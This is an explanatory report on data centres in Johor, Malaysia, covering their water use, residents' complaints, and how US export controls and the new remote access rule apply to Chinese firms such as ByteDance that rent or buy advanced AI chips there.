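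In late 2025 the state also banned two categories of data centre. One such site could need up to 50 million litres of water a day, more than twice what the state has allocated to all its operating data centres. Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) reported that the state wants operators who need more cooling water to get it from Johor Special Water.

EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) reports that 19 operating centres originally requested 73.088 million litres of treated water a day and were allocated 21.277 million, or 1.05% of the state's output. The Star's *Data centres use just over 1% of Johor's treated water output* (2026) described the allocation as water use, but actual use may differ from the amount approved. MY06 would need an estimated 4.2 million litres a day at full load, equal to about a fifth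 of the total allocation.

A small share of the state's output can still be a problem locally, or in a drought. State councillor Mohamad Fazli Mohamad Salleh told the assembly that drought and El Niño were lowering water levels at six dams, and that data centres were not to blame because their treated water comes from the Johor River. His explanation addresses the complaint about the dams, but not whether the river could support a much larger industry in a dry year. In October, *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (Alhadjri, 2026) reported a federal minister's warning that projects sometimes win approval without regard to the available water.

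### Residents' objections

The best-documented complaints come from Iskandar Puteri. In February 2026, residents there protested over a data-centre complex in the area, in what Reuters described as the first protests of their kind in Malaysia. People in the Nusantara Prima and Nusa Bayu townships have complained of dust from construction. Residents did not name a BDC site in any of these complaints. BDC's MY06 site is in Sedenak and its MY07 site is in Ulu Tiram.

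Mustaffa also interviewed a homeowner near a 64 MW data centre under development in the same city by TM Nxera, a joint venture of Telekom Malaysia and Singtel's data-centre arm. The homeowner had put her new house up for sale, partly because of the high-voltage lines nearby, and had received only two enquiries in six months. The pylons may put buyers off, but she also blamed a saturated market. Johor had 4,222 completed homes and 9,946 serviced apartments unsold in the first half of 2026, the most of any Malaysian state. Scientific evidence does not establish a health risk at the distances that worried residents.

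Chief minister Onn Hafiz Ghazi responded to concerns about water and electricity on 27 November, saying that Johor would not sacrifice residents' wellbeing for investment, according to Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026). Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) reports that he rejected claims that data centres would disrupt the water supply, and said the state had approved less water than they had requested.

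In July 2026 an analyst at the property firm Savills told Reuters that tighter scrutiny in Malaysia might send investment to other countries, and that interest in Thailand was already growing. But in September the Thai government went further than Malaysia and suspended construction of 49 data-centre projects.

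## May Chinese companies use advanced chips in Malaysia?

Chinese companies may sometimes use advanced American AI chips in Malaysia, depending mainly on who owns the chips. A company with a Chinese parent needs a US licence to buy them, wherever it operates. Until 19 November 2026, it could rent the same chips from a non-Chinese owner without a licence. The owner now needs a licence to supply Chinese companies with more computing power than about 330 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips provide. Recommendation systems, such as the software that chooses which videos a TikTok user sees, are exempt.

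These limits come from US law, not Malaysian law. They apply in Johor because American export controls continue to apply to a product after it leaves the United States. The controls cover the original sale, later shipments from Malaysia to another country, and transfers between companies inside Malaysia. They also cover advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, such as Nvidia chips from Taiwan.

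### Smuggling, buying and renting

Public debate about Chinese access to chips in Malaysia often runs together three activities that the law treats differently.

| Activity | Example | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling chips into China | A Malaysian company buys servers and secretly ships them to Shanghai | Illegal | Illegal, and most shipments to Malaysia now need a licence too |
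| Buying chips through a Chinese-owned subsidiary | ByteDance's Malaysian company buys Blackwell servers for a hall in Johor | Licence required from November 2023 | Licence still required |
| Renting computing power from a non-Chinese owner | A cloud company keeps servers in Johor and sells ByteDance time on them | No licence required | Licence required above a set amount of computing power, except for recommendation systems |

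The suspicions about Megaspeed concern smuggling, while ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani is a rental.

### The licence for Chinese-owned buyers

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, depended on where the chips were going. A Chinese company could still buy them for a subsidiary in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap. Since 17 November 2023, a seller has needed a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* lists 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia and Iran.

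ByteDance's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese because the test is based on where the parent company has its headquarters, and ByteDance's are in Beijing. The holding company's registration in the Cayman Islands makes no difference. A licence would also be hard to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule, applies a presumption of denial to companies with a Chinese parent, including those outside China.

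In May 2025 it became less clear whether this requirement still applied. BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued that January, and would not enforce it in the meantime. Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that the Diffusion Rule had also moved the 2023 requirement to a different part of the regulations. A seller could therefore argue that BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement too.

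BIS rejected that reading a year later, in guidance of 31 May 2026, saying that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout because it was older than the Diffusion Rule. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity that the rollback had created. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits* stresses that the requirement applies even if the company receiving the chips is located outside China.

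The guidance was more lenient about chips already in place. US rules normally forbid anyone to use, store or service a product knowing that someone exported it illegally, so a data centre with unlicensed chips might have had to switch them off. BIS said the guidance did not require operators to do so "until further notice". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items* adds that this applied to "bona fide" operators that otherwise followed the export rules. The leniency did not extend to new sales.

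### What the remote access rule requires

None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting computing power. BIS had concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that US controls therefore did not bar data centres from giving customers remote access to chips that could not be exported to their countries.

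The remote access rule changed this. BIS announced it on 16 November 2026, and it took effect when the Federal Register published it three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The rule uses "SI" ("super intelligence") where earlier rules used "AI", because of a presidential order on terminology.

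The main provision of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give Chinese companies "direct or indirect access" to a significant volume of computing power. The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP). The rule also applies to companies from Macau and the rest of Group D:5.

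The requirement covers indirect access, so it still applies when a reseller sits between the data centre and a Chinese customer. Splitting the work between buildings may not avoid it either, because according to Morrison Foerster the threshold also applies across "linked data centers", meaning networked sites that share resources and balance workloads as one system.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately ignores warning signs. Under the rule, chip exporters and data centres should also investigate who owns or controls their customers.

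If a data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips arrive, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a licence. A data centre that was already doing so has 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. Otherwise it will "face future export restrictions". It must hold the licence by then, so a slow decision could interrupt service even if the operator applied on time. BIS will decide these applications case by case, which is more favourable than the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers.

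A separate provision now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS chose these countries because it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The exception is companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, which are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are due monthly.

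That exemption covers only the licence for the destination. Zenlayer, the Los Angeles cloud provider that took over Megaspeed's capacity at BDC, could probably bring chips into Malaysia under the exemption, but it would still need a licence to rent more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese customers. BDC also has an American owner, but that may not help its tenants. The exemption depends on which company receives the chips, and BDC's tenants or their suppliers usually own the servers.

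### How few chips reach the threshold

TPP measures a chip's computing power. It is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, can perform roughly 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 36,000. The exact figure varies a little between versions of the chip. On that estimate:

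- 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3, so the 334th chip takes a data centre over the threshold
- 334 chips × 1.8 kW = about 0.6 MW of IT load
- 36,000 chips × 36,000 TPP = about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the threshold

Five NVL72 racks, with 72 chips each, would be enough to reach the threshold, and they would use about 3% of the 19 MW in MY06's first building. A threshold this low exempts a laboratory or a small business, but hardly any customer that needs its own hall for AI.

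More of the older chips fit under the threshold. Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips of early 2025, or about 15,800 TPP each, which is about the TPP of an H100. At that rate, the threshold is about 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. If Aolani was running roughly 3,300 H100s in March 2026, all for ByteDance, it was already at more than four times the threshold without its planned Blackwell cluster.

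The abandoned Diffusion Rule would have been looser in some ways. It gave Malaysia, like other middle-tier countries, a quota of 790 million TPP, which is 66 times the new threshold for a data centre serving Chinese companies. The 36,000 chips planned for ByteDance would still have exceeded that national quota by about 60%.

### Applying the rules to ByteDance

ByteDance's lease at MY06 does not in itself breach any of these rules. The rules control advanced chips and the computing power they provide, and a colocation lease includes neither. If ByteDance fills its halls with storage and ordinary web servers, it needs no advanced-chip licence, however many megawatts it uses.

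Whether ByteDance needed a licence for any advanced chips it owns there depends on when they arrived. Chindata had finished 61 MW at MY06 by mid-2023, before the headquarters test began that November. ByteDance could have bought Nvidia's best chips for those halls at the time without a licence, but its subsidiary would have needed one for any bought after the test began. There is no public record of ByteDance receiving such a licence for Malaysia or installing its own advanced chips at MY06.

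The remote access rule matters most if another company owns the chips and rents them to ByteDance, as Aolani does. That company must now obtain a licence, reduce the supply to 12 million TPP or show that the work is exempt. If the servers were in a BDC building, BDC might also have duties, since the rule lists the "owner" and "operator" of a data centre among those who may need a licence. A landlord could argue that it supplies electricity, not computing power. Lenders and lawyers will probably want BIS to settle that point before they rely on this argument.

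The exemption for recommendation systems could be very valuable to ByteDance. BIS cites online retailers and social media companies as examples of businesses that use these systems, and says that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. Training and running the models that rank TikTok videos should qualify, and suggesting products in TikTok's online shop probably would too.

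But the exemption depends on what the computers are doing, so owning a social media company does not exempt all of ByteDance's work. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind its chatbot Doubao, would not count as a recommendation system, so training one would not qualify. Most of the AI research that ByteDance reportedly wanted the Aolani cluster for would not qualify either. Some work is harder to classify. A large model might label videos for TikTok's recommendations and also answer questions in a chatbot, and an advertising system might both choose and generate advertisements.

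The same chips can do all of this, so a cluster could rank videos during the day and train a language model overnight. An inspector could count the chips to check whether they exceeded the threshold, but would need workload records to know whether the exemption applied. ByteDance has not published how many advanced chips it uses in Malaysia or how it divides their time between tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its computing there now needs a licence.

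### The arguments over the restrictions

The US government's case rests on two risks. Chips sold to Malaysia could be diverted to China, and a Chinese company can train a powerful model on chips that never leave Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that such models could support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as bringing remote access into line with existing limits on shipping hardware.

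The government has a good argument on training, because a company that trains a model in Johor can copy the finished model to Beijing as a file, even if the hardware stays outside China. But the new rule is incomplete here too, because it removes the Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A Chinese company that trains a model on licensed computing power, or within the threshold, does not face those controls when it transfers the model to China.

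Nvidia and the cloud companies have the better argument about the earlier rules. The 2009 and 2014 opinions support Nvidia's statement that those rules allowed clouds like Aolani's by design. The owner of rented chips can cut off a customer's access, which is impossible once a chip has been smuggled. That makes renting less risky than a sale, but only if the owner knows its customers and is willing to cut them off.

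BIS and the industry may still dispute whether earlier deals were lawful. The new rule includes statements about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If BIS treats some earlier rentals as violations, suppliers could face penalties for deals they believed were lawful. The firm advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power across sites.

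Another concern is that the remote access rule requires companies with little connection to the United States to check what a distant customer will do with their equipment. US controls often exempt a foreign-made product if American components make up only a small share of its value. The rule removes that exemption for the chips it covers, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by building the chips into a foreign server.

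The government has also drawn criticism for how it wrote the rule. BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". That does not show the rule is bad, but BIS staff will have to interpret its definitions and process the licences.

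The rule's timing suggests that politics played a part. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Stan reported that Huang had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, said the Commerce Department was under pressure over claims that it had ignored smuggling. President Trump was also about to meet President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and Reuters noted that Trump often threatens or takes action on technology before such meetings. Washington could therefore soften the rule as part of a wider deal with China, although the security argument for it does not depend on the timing.

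### Malaysia's response

Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion for data centres since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reported RM123.5 billion of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and warned that projects relying on Chinese demand for AI could be at risk. Only part of that total depends on Chinese customers. American cloud companies are also investing in Malaysia, and the exemption for US-headquartered companies gives them an advantage over local and Singaporean competitors.

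The Malaysian government has chosen to cooperate with Washington. On 18 November, two days after BIS announced the rule, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said data-centre operators should comply with it. He had little room to refuse, because BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter chip controls or a lower status in the US export system.

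On 24 November, after the US blacklisted Megaspeed and six other companies, the trade ministry went further and advised data centre operators not to host the seven, lease space to them or provide them with services (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Only two of the seven, Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix and a company called MSFusion, are listed under Malaysia (Faisal, *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms*, 2026). MIDA, the investment agency, was to notify every operator in the country.

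This is advice, not a legal ban. ByteDance is not one of the seven, so BDC can follow the advice and keep its anchor tenant. The advice is much easier to apply than the remote access rule, because an operator can check a tenant's name against a list but may be unable to see which company is using a cloud provider's chips or for what.

Malaysia is considering a law to monitor how data centres use advanced chips. Since July 2025 the trade ministry has required a permit to export or trans-ship high-performance American AI chips, but this gives officials no information about chips that stay in the country. A monitoring law could let them inspect data centres and check the chips there against import records. To apply the exemption for recommendation systems, they would also need access to workload records, which cloud companies and their customers usually treat as confidential.
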